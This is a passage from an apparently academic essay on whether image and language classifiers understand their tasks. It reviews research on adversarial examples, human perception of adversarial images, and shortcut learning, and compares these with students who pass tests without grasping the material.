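| Altered towards one fixed label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

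Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed version's 43.7% is lower than 63.3% but more surprising. In that version, every training image that looks like a dog is labeled "cat", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary dogs cats and score about 0%. This network must often have used the invisible patterns instead, and they gave it the right answer on unaltered photographs.

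Gabriel Goh pointed out that the alterations can also add a little of what people would recognise in the new class, and that a network can get a little accuracy from this in the random version. This is less likely to explain accuracy in the fixed version, where the visible features mostly point to the wrong label.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, making training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with some resistance to attack, but the effect is weaker than it first appeared. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Their classifier had a robust accuracy of 42.2% when each colour value could change by up to 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 2.0%,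 compared with 61.6% for a network with adversarial training.

If this explanation is right, a photograph of a dog altered so that the network sees a cat does contain evidence that it is a cat, and the same kind of evidence works well on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon" because people decide that the label should depend on the visible shape rather than the faint pattern.

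The answer "cat" is still wrong, however, so step 2 holds. If somebody plants fingerprints at a crime scene, a detective may reasonably rely on them and accuse an innocent person, but the accusation is false. The explanation does more to weaken step 3, which says that whoever understood the task would not err in this way, since planted evidence can fool competent detectives. A defender of step 3 could reply that the network saw the whole dog, so it is like a detective who makes the accusation with the suspect's alibi in plain view.

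### Telling patterns from plain bugs

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples may have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran had already made some that don't depend on patterns in the data. He altered images so that they fooled one network but not a group of other networks trained in the same way. When he trained a new network on these images with their wrong labels, it learned nothing that helped with ordinary photographs. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and got test accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8% on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing. Networks trained on their copies of Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled sets reached 62.0% and 33.4%.

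They call such examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular trained network. To find out how common these are, they trained four more networks that differed from the one under attack only in their random starting values. If an alteration adds a real sign of a cat, the four should notice it as well. Let $\tilde f$ be the average output of the four networks, $x$ the original image and $x'$ the altered one. Crawford and colleagues compute

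$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho}$$

where $JS$ is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities and $\rho$ is its average value for pairs of real images with the two labels involved. A result of 1 means that the other networks find the dog and its altered copy as different as a real dog and a real cat. A result near 0 means that the alteration made almost no difference to them.

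| Limit per colour value | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks with $JS_\Delta$ below 0.01 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

So bugs make up a large share of the successful attacks when the permitted change is tiny, and almost none when it is 8/255. The exact share depends on the cutoff used to separate the two kinds of attack, and Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp boundary between them.

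They also found that bugs are fragile. They flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and shifted the colours of adversarial examples, as they had with the training images. Examples from an ordinary attack kept the attacker's label 95% of the time, but about 86% of the bugs went back to the correct label. A training method called sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours parameter settings whose close neighbours also do well, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not increase the size of the change needed to manipulate the patterns that the networks share. This is good evidence that bugs and the shared patterns are separate weaknesses.

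A bug satisfies step 2 without the complications about hidden evidence, because the network gets the image wrong both by our standard and by the standard of other networks with the same design and training data. The change to the panda was 0.007 per value, a little under 2/255. Crawford and colleagues would expect both kinds of adversarial example at that size, but they studied smaller images and different networks, so we can't tell from their figures which kind the panda is for GoogLeNet.

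### Features that share space

Another explanation for adversarial examples is the way a network stores features. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. There may be more features than numbers. ResNet-18, for example, computes its scores for 1,000 ImageNet categories from a list of 512 numbers. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so some of the 1,000 categories' directions have to overlap. Storing features in overlapping directions is called superposition.

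Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the list of numbers as $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how active the feature is. If each direction has length 1, reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the intended signal, and the sum is interference from the other features, each contributing in proportion to its overlap with feature $j$. In a natural image most features are inactive, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can change many of them slightly at once. If 50 features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.2 adds $50 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 1$ to the reading for "gibbon", as much as fully activating the "gibbon" feature itself would. Small changes add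 up here as they do in the linear account, but this account also predicts which changes will do the most damage.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the prediction on an artificial task. Each input contains several numbers for each class, and the right label is the class whose numbers have the largest total. The network has to squeeze this information into fewer dimensions than there are classes. If $W_e$ is the matrix that does the squeezing and $w_j$ is the direction along which the network reads class $j$, the best way to push an input from class $j$ towards class $k$ is a change $\delta$ that satisfies

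$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

They then ran a standard attack that did not use this formula and measured the cosine similarity between the changes it found and the predicted ones. Cosine similarity is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. Random changes scored 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

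The task also removes the usual worry about step 2. The right label is found by addition, so the researchers could recompute it after every attack, and they counted an attack as successful only if the right label had stayed the same.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues used the directions in a classifier's last layer to predict an attack's side effects. For example, an attack that changes the label from "truck" to "car" might also lower the score for "horse" and raise the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when they forced the network to represent its ten classes in two dimensions. But that network had a test accuracy of only 58.7%, so it is hardly the kind of accurate model the 2014 argument is about. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16.

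Superposition can also arise without a forced limit. When the researchers removed the limit and put a heavier penalty on large weights, a common training practice, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary, and they expect it to matter more in some networks than in others.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, seriously consider whether superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition made a network more vulnerable and that adversarial training reduced superposition. For a real image classifier, they could show only that networks trained to resist attacks seem to have less superposition, judging by how easily another program could separate their features. Nobody can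 yet adjust superposition directly in such a network to test how it affects vulnerability.

They also reinterpret the experiment with the mislabelled photographs. On their view, an attack that makes a network label a dog "cat" activates a combination of features that interfere with "cat". Each of those features is useful for some purpose, so a new network trained on the altered images learns them. If so, the experiment doesn't prove that a faint, invisible pattern means "cat". The two accounts make similar predictions about test accuracy, so the original results don't show which is correct.

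### How many images a network calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues study how large a network's categories are. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible images that the network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They sample this set by adjusting random noise, as in their tests of confidence on meaningless images, and estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy.

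One of their measures is the participation ratio. Write $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ for the amounts by which the samples vary along each of their main directions. Then

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

This is 1 if all the variation is along one direction, and it equals the number of directions if they all share the variation equally. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. For a standard network, the samples of each category had a participation ratio of about 3,060, while the real photographs in that category had a ratio of about 10. A second method, which uses the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. (The paper's headline comparison of 3,060 with 20 mixes the two measures.)

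Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples occur because the set of images a network labels as cats extends in nearly every direction in the space of possible images. Such a set comes close to every point in the space, so every photograph of a dog is near an image that the network labels as a cat. For an idealised category shaped like an ellipsoid, they calculated that the average squared distance from a random image to the category fell from about 500 to about 50 as the category's dimension rose from very low to the full 3,072.

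They then compared 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust networks had categories with fewer dimensions, and random images were farther from those categories. Even the most robust had participation ratios of about 250. The correlation supports the explanation but doesn't establish causation, since adversarial training could separately shrink the categories and improve robustness.

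The comparison with people is less secure. Salvatore and colleagues use photographs from standard collections to represent what a person would call a cat, but people also recognise cats in drawings, in negatives and through rain. More importantly, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after any change too faint to see, in any of the 3,072 directions. Anyone who uses adversarial examples as evidence against classifiers has to accept this, because otherwise the altered panda might not be a panda. The set of images a person would call a cat therefore also extends in all 3,072 directions, even if only slightly in most of them.

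The participation ratio gives little weight to directions in which a set extends only slightly, so faint noise would hardly raise it above 10. But if we add noise that varies equally in every direction and has as much total variation as the photographs themselves, the formula above gives a ratio of about 40. With ten times as much noise, the ratio would be about 870, though people might no longer be confident that the photographs show cats.

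This matters because the network's samples began as noise and probably kept much of it, while the photographs never had any. To make the comparison fair, somebody would also have to show people noise and adjust it until they were confident that they saw a cat. The resulting images would surely vary in more than 10 dimensions.

So photographs are not a fair stand-in, and the gap between 3,060 and 10 exaggerates the difference between networks and people. There is still a difference, because the network's samples look like static, and nobody would be 90% sure that they show cats. This objection doesn't affect the comparison among the 18 networks, which doesn't use the photographs. For step 2, the measurements suggest that confident errors occur throughout the space of possible images, though most are on images that show nothing, where the right answer would be "none of these".

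### Knowledge, defect or artefact

Some people take the experiment with mislabelled photographs to show that networks detect things that we can't. A network may pick up real signs of cats that our eyes miss, just as a dog can follow a trail that its owner can't smell. Others see a defect, because the network relies on something that has no connection with being a cat.

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed a third possibility. Some of these patterns may be artefacts, which arise from the interaction between the data and the way a network processes them. He compares them to lens flare in a photograph, which comes from the way light behaves inside a working camera and not from an object in the scene. Someone who understands this can use the flare to work out where the sun was, but someone who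 doesn't might mistake it for an object in the sky. Buckner concludes that we could lose something by discarding such patterns, but that it is dangerous to rely on them before we know what produces them.

The experiments so far don't distinguish knowledge from artefacts. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks of several designs could learn from the mislabelled photographs, which rules out a quirk of one network. But an artefact could appear in many designs of network, just as lens flare appears in many makes of camera. Crawford and colleagues' test doesn't rule out a shared artefact either, because their four extra networks had the same design and training data as the one under attack.

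The training and test photographs also came from the same collection. A pattern that comes from the fine texture of fur should help identify cats anywhere, but one that comes from the collection's cameras or file compression will fail on photographs from elsewhere. Testing on more images from the collection won't distinguish the two, just as examining more emeralds today wouldn't rule out "grue". Somebody would have to trace the pattern to its source or test it on photographs made in a different way.

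If the source is fur, the errors mostly reflect a difference between what the network can detect and what we can see. We would make similar mistakes if we could see such fine texture and someone altered it. On a dependence account like Woodward's, though, the network would have a reliable sign of cats but still not grasp what it indicates, because putting a cat's texture on a dog doesn't make the dog a cat. If the source is the file compression, the complaint that the network uses the wrong grounds is correct.

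Superposition gives the least support to the claim that understanding is missing. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, the network had learned to add up the evidence for each class and lacked only the capacity to represent the classes separately. Similarly, a person who understands long multiplication can lose track of the digits when doing it in her head, and we would blame her memory. The network's errors arise after it receives the input, so they don't reflect a difference in perception either. If real image classifiers fail mainly in this way, they could have learned the concepts that determine the label and still be easy to fool.

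The explanation that adversarial examples leave the data manifold and the explanation that networks are too linear both describe how a network comes to compute the wrong function away from its data. If understanding a task means labeling inputs correctly wherever the right label is obvious, both are direct evidence against understanding. On stricter views, they are only a reason to investigate further, because a network could label inputs badly outside the data while labeling those within it for the right reasons.

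Bugs and oversized categories are harder to explain by saying that the network detects features people miss. A bug isn't a response to anything that the network's own copies can detect, so the network hasn't found a hidden sign of a cat. The bug is therefore a gap in the network's grasp of the task, but possibly a small one, since flipping the picture or shifting its colours usually restores the right answer. A network whose "cat" category is so large that it labels static a cat with 90% confidence has a more general problem. It may be very good at telling cats from dogs, but it can't tell cats from images with nothing in them, and on Freeborn's account or Woodward's, being able to do so is part of understanding what a cat looks like.

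## Comparisons with human perception and human students

Step 3 of the argument from confident errors is that whoever understood a task would not make such errors. People understand pictures of cats and dogs, so one way to test this claim is to show them adversarial images. Goodfellow argued that if our brains made the same kind of mistake as networks, these images would work on us as optical illusions, and he later helped test whether they do.

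### Adversarial images shown to people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people. Because nobody can compute the gradient of a human brain, they attacked ten image classifiers at once, hoping that changes that fooled all ten would also fool people. They also gave the classifiers an initial layer that blurs images towards the edges, as the eye does.

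Each participant chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". A picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds before flashing patterns replaced it. The attack changed each colour value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is noticeable on a screen. For comparison, participants also saw pictures with the same pattern of changes applied upside down. These were just as noisy, but the pattern no longer fitted the picture.

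People's error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher when the pattern was the right way up than when it was upside down, according to a reanalysis of these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores, was 0.66, usually considered a medium effect. The same attack had a success rate of between 57% and 89% against two networks that were not used to make the images.

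Elsayed and colleagues also included trials in which neither answer was right. A participant might see a picture of an airplane that had been altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People picked the answer that the picture had been altered towards more often than chance, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see.

With no time limit, people generally gave the right answer, but the adversarial pattern still had some effect. When Veerabadran and colleagues let 50 people look at the pictures of cats and dogs for as long as they liked, the error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial pattern and 8.9% with the control. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern may have covered useful parts of some pictures.

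They then tried much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps per colour value, in three experiments with about 390 people each. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one picture, with no time limit, and had to say which looked more like a cat. The picture might show an omelet, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards something else. People tended to choose the version that networks rated more cat-like. Even changes of 2 steps had an effect, but people chose the predicted version only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

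The changes push people's answers in the same direction as networks' answers, but much less. Answers to this question were also easier to influence than answers to the one in step 2, because someone can think that one omelet looks slightly more like a cat than another without mistaking either for a cat. When people had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made relatively few errors, even at 16 steps.

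Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got far larger effects by using adversarially trained networks to design the changes. They recruited 119 people online, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and offered nine categories, including dog, frog and crab. The largest changes in the main comparison averaged about 20 steps per colour value, roughly 11 times the size of the change to the panda. Random noise of that size hardly affects what people see, and changes designed with an ordinary network also had little effect. With changes designed using an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

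These effects are similar in size to those in machines, although people needed about twice as large a change as a comparable adversarially trained network did. Varying how long the pictures were shown, from 100 to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

It is less clear that the participants were wrong. If most people see a crab in a picture that used to show a dog, the right label is no longer obvious, and the changes may have turned it into a picture of a crab. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their changes small enough that people with unlimited time still saw the original animal. The results of Gaziv and colleagues are therefore better evidence that the adversarially trained networks had learned some of the features people use than that people make the errors described in step 2.

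The experiments support a limited version of step 3. People who have time to look do not confidently call a panda a gibbon because of a change they can't see. But every attack tested on people so far was designed with a network, and attacks designed with one network can be weak even against another network. In the 2013 experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, the smallest changes that fooled one digit classifier rarely fooled another, so testing the second classifier only with those images could have made it seem nearly immune. The comparison of 52% with 85.3% is fairer because the network was also tested with an attack designed with another network. Even so, nobody knows how an attack computed from a particular person's brain would affect that person.

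### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to predict networks' mistakes. They ran eight experiments online, most with about 200 participants, and set no time limit. The first used 48 of the fooling images made by Nguyen and colleagues. Participants saw each image with the network's label and a random label from another image, and had to "think like a machine". They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In later experiments, participants chose among all 48 labels, and did about as well when simply asked what the image was.

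Zhou and Firestone emphasised how many participants did better than chance, which was around 90% in several of the experiments. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that this measure makes weak agreement look strong. With 48 labels to choose from, a participant counted as beating chance if she matched the network on just 2 of the 48 images. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have "agreed" with the network. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead:

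| Images | Choice | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images | All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static | Eight images to match with a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | The nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
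| Altered 3D objects | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with the network on half of the images or more.

How often people agree with the network also depends on which labels they can choose from. The network labels one fooling image, which has a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. "Volcano" is easy to pick over "bagel" and "penguin", but harder to pick over "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also have a glowing orange curve. Dujmović and colleagues tested ten images with 200 people, half of whom saw random alternatives and half alternatives that shared a visible feature with the image. The first group agreed with the network 49.8% of the time and the second 28.5%, when guessing would give 25%. The network had given the same labels with over 99% confidence against all 999 alternatives.

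The researchers chose the harder alternatives by eye, which biased that experiment against agreement, much as random labels bias it toward agreement. Their other results don't depend on this choice. They made new images of static that a network classified confidently and asked people which of three best matched a label. People agreed with the network no more often than chance, both overall and on each image. The researchers also picked images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled alike. Two networks chosen at random agreed on these more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternatives were hard.

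People can see some of what makes a network answer "volcano", but usually not enough to reach that answer themselves. Zhou and Firestone offer a further explanation, which still holds after the reanalysis. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. A classifier has to pick one of its labels, so it cannot separately indicate that an image merely resembles something. Its answer "bagel" may mean only that the image is more like a bagel than like anything else on its list.

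This is a good defence for some of the fooling images. But neither it nor the lack of a "none" option explains the networks' high confidence or GoogLeNet's misclassification of the panda.

### Where classifiers and people draw the line

Adversarial training makes a classifier respond more like a person to small changes in an image. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested images that were further from ordinary photographs. They used an image generator to produce pictures on which two of four attack-resistant ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people judged 1,008 of these pictures, choosing between the two classifiers' answers with no time limit.

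People usually agreed with one another. A participant's answer matched the majority answer of the other nine people who saw the picture about 85% to 87% of the time, while the four classifiers matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The classifiers' scores had to average about 50%, because whenever a person agreed with one of the two classifiers being compared, she disagreed with the other. The more informative result is that no classifier did much better than the others. A classifier that drew its boundaries where people do would have scored about 86%, according to the researchers' simulations.

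A better comparison uses 17 other attack-resistant classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that more robust classifiers agreed with people more. A classifier can therefore stop making errors like the one with the panda and still sort unfamiliar images quite differently from us. This matters if understanding a task means getting the right answer wherever it is plain. On strange pictures like these, though, the only evidence of the right answer is agreement among people.

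### Performance and competence

If networks make errors that people don't, the cause might be a lack of knowledge or an obstacle that keeps the network from using what it knows. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone applied a distinction from linguistics to this question. Competence is the knowledge or capacity a system has, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Most English speakers get lost in "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit ran away" because of the limits of their memory. They know the grammar and can work the sentence out with a pencil and paper.

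Firestone argued for "species-fair" comparisons, which put similar limits on people and machines or give each a version of the task that suits it. The panda image may be an unfair comparison by this standard. People may resist such faint changes only because their eyes are limited, as Zhou and Firestone had already suggested.

Dujmović and colleagues answer that many attacks use changes people can easily see, such as changing an object's colours or turning it to an unusual angle. People notice these changes and ignore them. Elsayed and colleagues also ran something close to a direct test, though for another purpose. Five of the ten networks they attacked had been trained with the layer that imitates the eye's blurring. Two of these, a ResNet and an Inception network, labelled none of the adversarial images correctly, but got between 73% and 87% right when the pattern was upside down. So this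 kind of blurring, at least, didn't protect a network from an attack designed with the blurring in mind. Eyesight therefore can't fully explain why people resist these attacks, though it may still explain why they resist the faintest changes.

A network's defender can also misuse the distinction to excuse any failure, by saying that the network has the competence and that something got in the way. We can test this claim only if the defender names the obstacle and somebody can remove it without making the task easier in other ways. Giving a reader pencil and paper meets this condition, because it helps the reader's memory and leaves the sentence unchanged. Removing the noise from the panda image doesn't, because we wanted to test whether the network could ignore the noise.

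Some defences of networks hold up, because removing the suspected obstacle improves performance. In the artificial task that Stevinson and colleagues used to study superposition, a network with as many dimensions as classes could no longer be fooled, which suggests that the obstacle had been too few dimensions. Andrew Lampinen found another example in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022). Earlier work had suggested that people handled sentences like the one about the mouse more reliably than language models did, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen added a short prompt, which contained much less than the human training, large models did better than the people had.

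Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call the mistake in such comparisons anthropocentric bias, and describe two forms of it in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024). One is overlooking obstacles that hide a model's competence, as in Lampinen's example. The other is denying that a model is competent just because it solves a problem differently from humans. They recommend combining careful behavioural tests with studies of what happens inside the model, and warn that a competent system could succeed and fail in different patterns from humans.

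GoogLeNet mislabelled a picture of a panda, and it isn't biased to say so. But it could be biased to infer that the network doesn't understand pandas because it fails where people succeed. Conversely, Miguel Eckstein and colleagues found in 2017 that people searching a scene often miss an object that is far too large for its surroundings, such as a giant toothbrush in a bathroom, while the networks they tested didn't. Nobody concludes from this that people don't know what a toothbrush looks like. Looking for things at a plausible size usually helps people, and they recognise the toothbrush once someone points to it. A defender of step 3 needs to explain why adversarial errors are different, and can't do so just by pointing out that people don't make them.

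### Benny's rules

Research on teaching has shown that students can pass tests without understanding the material. In *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (1973), Stanley Erlwanger described a twelve-year-old who was making better than average progress in mathematics. The boy's school used a programme called Individually Prescribed Instruction, in which each pupil worked alone through booklets and tests. An adult marked the tests against an answer key, and pupils moved to the next unit once they had enough right answers.

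Erlwanger asked Benny to work some problems aloud and explain them. Benny wrote 2/10 as 1.2 and 5/10 as 1.5. His rule was to add the top and bottom numbers and then put in a decimal point. By this rule 4/11 and 11/4 are both 1.5, which didn't trouble him. He also thought that 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07, because each number has one digit after the point and so the answer should have two. That way of placing the point works for multiplication, where 0.3 × 0.4 is 0.12, so a pupil who had seen it work there would have had some reason to trust it.

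Benny knew that his answers were often marked wrong, but he had also seen this happen to answers that were equivalent to the right one, such as a fraction written in another form. He concluded that a problem could have several correct answers and that the marker would accept only the one on the key. So he treated mathematics as a search for that answer. Because he could blame the key for each wrong mark, the marks gave him little reason to doubt his rules.

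Erlwanger found the problem by asking for reasons and then testing each rule on a new case. He swapped the numbers in 4/11 to get a question on which the right rule and the suspected wrong one give different answers. A red square serves the same purpose for a classifier trained on red circles and blue squares. Turing also had this kind of examination in mind.

Benny's errors are hard to excuse as mere performance errors, because he wasn't tired or careless. He gave the answers his rules required and defended them. His explanations make his wrong answers good evidence of misunderstanding, because they show that the errors came from the same rules as his other answers.

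### The Force Concept Inventory

Interviewing every student in a class of 200 takes too long. In 1992 David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the *Force Concept Inventory*, a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics. It requires almost no calculation, and its wrong options are common mistaken beliefs about motion. One question asks about a collision between a heavy truck and a small car. By Newton's third law, the two push on each other equally hard, but many students who can recite the law answer that the truck pushes harder.

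Eric Mazur, who taught physics at Harvard, thought the test was too easy for his students until he gave it to them. He recalled in *Peer Instruction* (1997) that one student asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them or how she thought about these things. Many students did poorly on the test even though they could solve standard problems that looked much harder. Mazur concluded that they had learned recipes for solving particular types of problems.

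Richard Hake collected results from 62 introductory courses with more than 6,500 students, most of them tested with the inventory, and published them in 1998. He measured how much of the possible improvement each class achieved:

$$g = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{100\% - \text{score before}}$$

In 14 courses taught mainly by lectures and standard exercises, the average $g$ was 0.23, so a class that started at 40% would finish at about 54%. In 48 courses where students worked through conceptual questions and got immediate feedback, the average was 0.48, and the same class would finish at about 69%. The courses weren't assigned at random, so better teachers or keener students may explain part of the difference.

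Solving more standard problems doesn't seem to improve students' understanding much. Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak (2002) studied 27 students who had solved an average of about 1,500 textbook problems, with some solving as many as 2,900. Many still had well-known difficulties with mechanics, and the number of problems they had solved was only weakly related to how well they understood the concepts. With only 27 students, a modest benefit would have been easy to miss.

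Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller analysed students' answers to the inventory in 1995 and found that questions meant to test the same part of the force concept did not group together as expected. They suggested that the test might measure separate pieces of knowledge rather than one coherent concept. Hestenes and Ibrahim Halloun disputed this, arguing in part that students who have not yet learned Newtonian mechanics would not be expected to have a coherent concept. Like any fixed test, the inventory would also become less informative if teachers coached students for its questions.

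These cases establish the weaker claim, that right answers on the usual test are not sufficient for understanding, as firmly for the physics students of 1992 as for the classifiers of 2014. They also make it harder to argue that exams fail only for machines. An exam works for people when its questions distinguish the right rule from the wrong ones that students actually use. Hestenes and his colleagues could write such questions because earlier researchers had listened to students explain their answers, and because many students share the same mistakes. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* similarly assumes that human misunderstandings are few and structured. Benny's rules suggest some caution about exams even for people, since one written around common mistakes could easily have missed his.

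Teachers do use something like step 3. When a student says that the truck pushes harder, they infer that she hasn't understood Newton's third law, however good her marks are. Besides the mistake itself, they consider that the question tests the law directly, that she has time to think, and that her answer fits a belief she also applies elsewhere. The altered panda is a direct test of labelling, and the network makes the same error if it runs again on the same image. But the error alone doesn't reveal a counterpart to the student's belief, a rule that explains both the wrong answer and the right ones.

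## Models that score well by using shortcuts

For some models, researchers have found a rule that explains both the right answers on the test and the wrong answers elsewhere. These models fail on plain English sentences, hospital X-rays and legal moves in a board game, so their failures don't depend on image changes too small for people to see.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. It illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When stars and moons could appear anywhere,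 it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by position instead of shape.

Unlike memorised answers, a shortcut passes a held-out test. In the example with stars and moons, a rule that counted white pixels would also have passed, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", and that the network could not have inferred it from its training data. But the network's designers could have ruled out the shortcut it learned, which was to use position, by choosing a convolutional network. Such a network looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, so it can't easily use position.

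Animals take shortcuts too. Rats, which have poor colour vision, once seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, when they were in fact smelling the paint. With such cases in mind, Geirhos and colleagues propose that we never credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains its results. This puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but researchers still have to find out whether a shortcut does explain the results. The data may contain a shortcut that the model doesn't use, or uses for only some of its answers.

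### Answering with half of the question

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed image captions to people online and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

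In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly without the premises, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it scored about 53%.

The people writing the hypotheses had left clues to the labels. To write something that had to be true, they often made the caption vaguer, so "dog" became "animal". To contradict a caption, they used words like "nobody" or said that somebody was sleeping, which rules out most activities. To write something that might be true, they added a purpose, such as catching a stick. The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example caption was about two dogs running through a field and the sample answers included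 "There are animals outdoors".

People who checked the examples one by one would not notice this fault, because it is in the collection as a whole and does not make any single label wrong.

The experiment proves that a shortcut exists. To see whether models that read both sentences use it, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and "hard" examples, which it had labeled incorrectly. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The gap is evidence that they do so to some extent, but a model that used only the same clues as the classifier would have scored 0% on the hard examples, so the best model must have used something else much of the time.

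Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, warn that a dataset can contain shortcuts even if a model can't solve it from half the input. They designed a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise (A, C or E) and another in each hypothesis (B, D or F). The pair of code words determines the label. For example, A with B means "entailment", A with F means "contradiction" and A with D means "neutral". Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so neither word reveals the label on its own, but a model that sees both can get every answer right without using the rest of the text.

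Real data also contain shortcuts that use both the premise and the hypothesis. A version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 70.1% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% from both sentences. When Feng and colleagues added just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, the model scored 74.6%, a gain equal to about 15% of the examples it had been getting wrong. In one example that it newly got right, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying, the extra word was "camera", and the model answered "contradiction".

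They describe the extra word as useless to people. That seems too strong, because people in front of cameras are usually smiling, so someone who had to guess would do well to guess contradiction. The model's answer is a reasonable guess from poor evidence, but the task is to judge what the premise implies rather than what is likely, and "camera" doesn't imply anything about crying.

### A test built around the suspected rule

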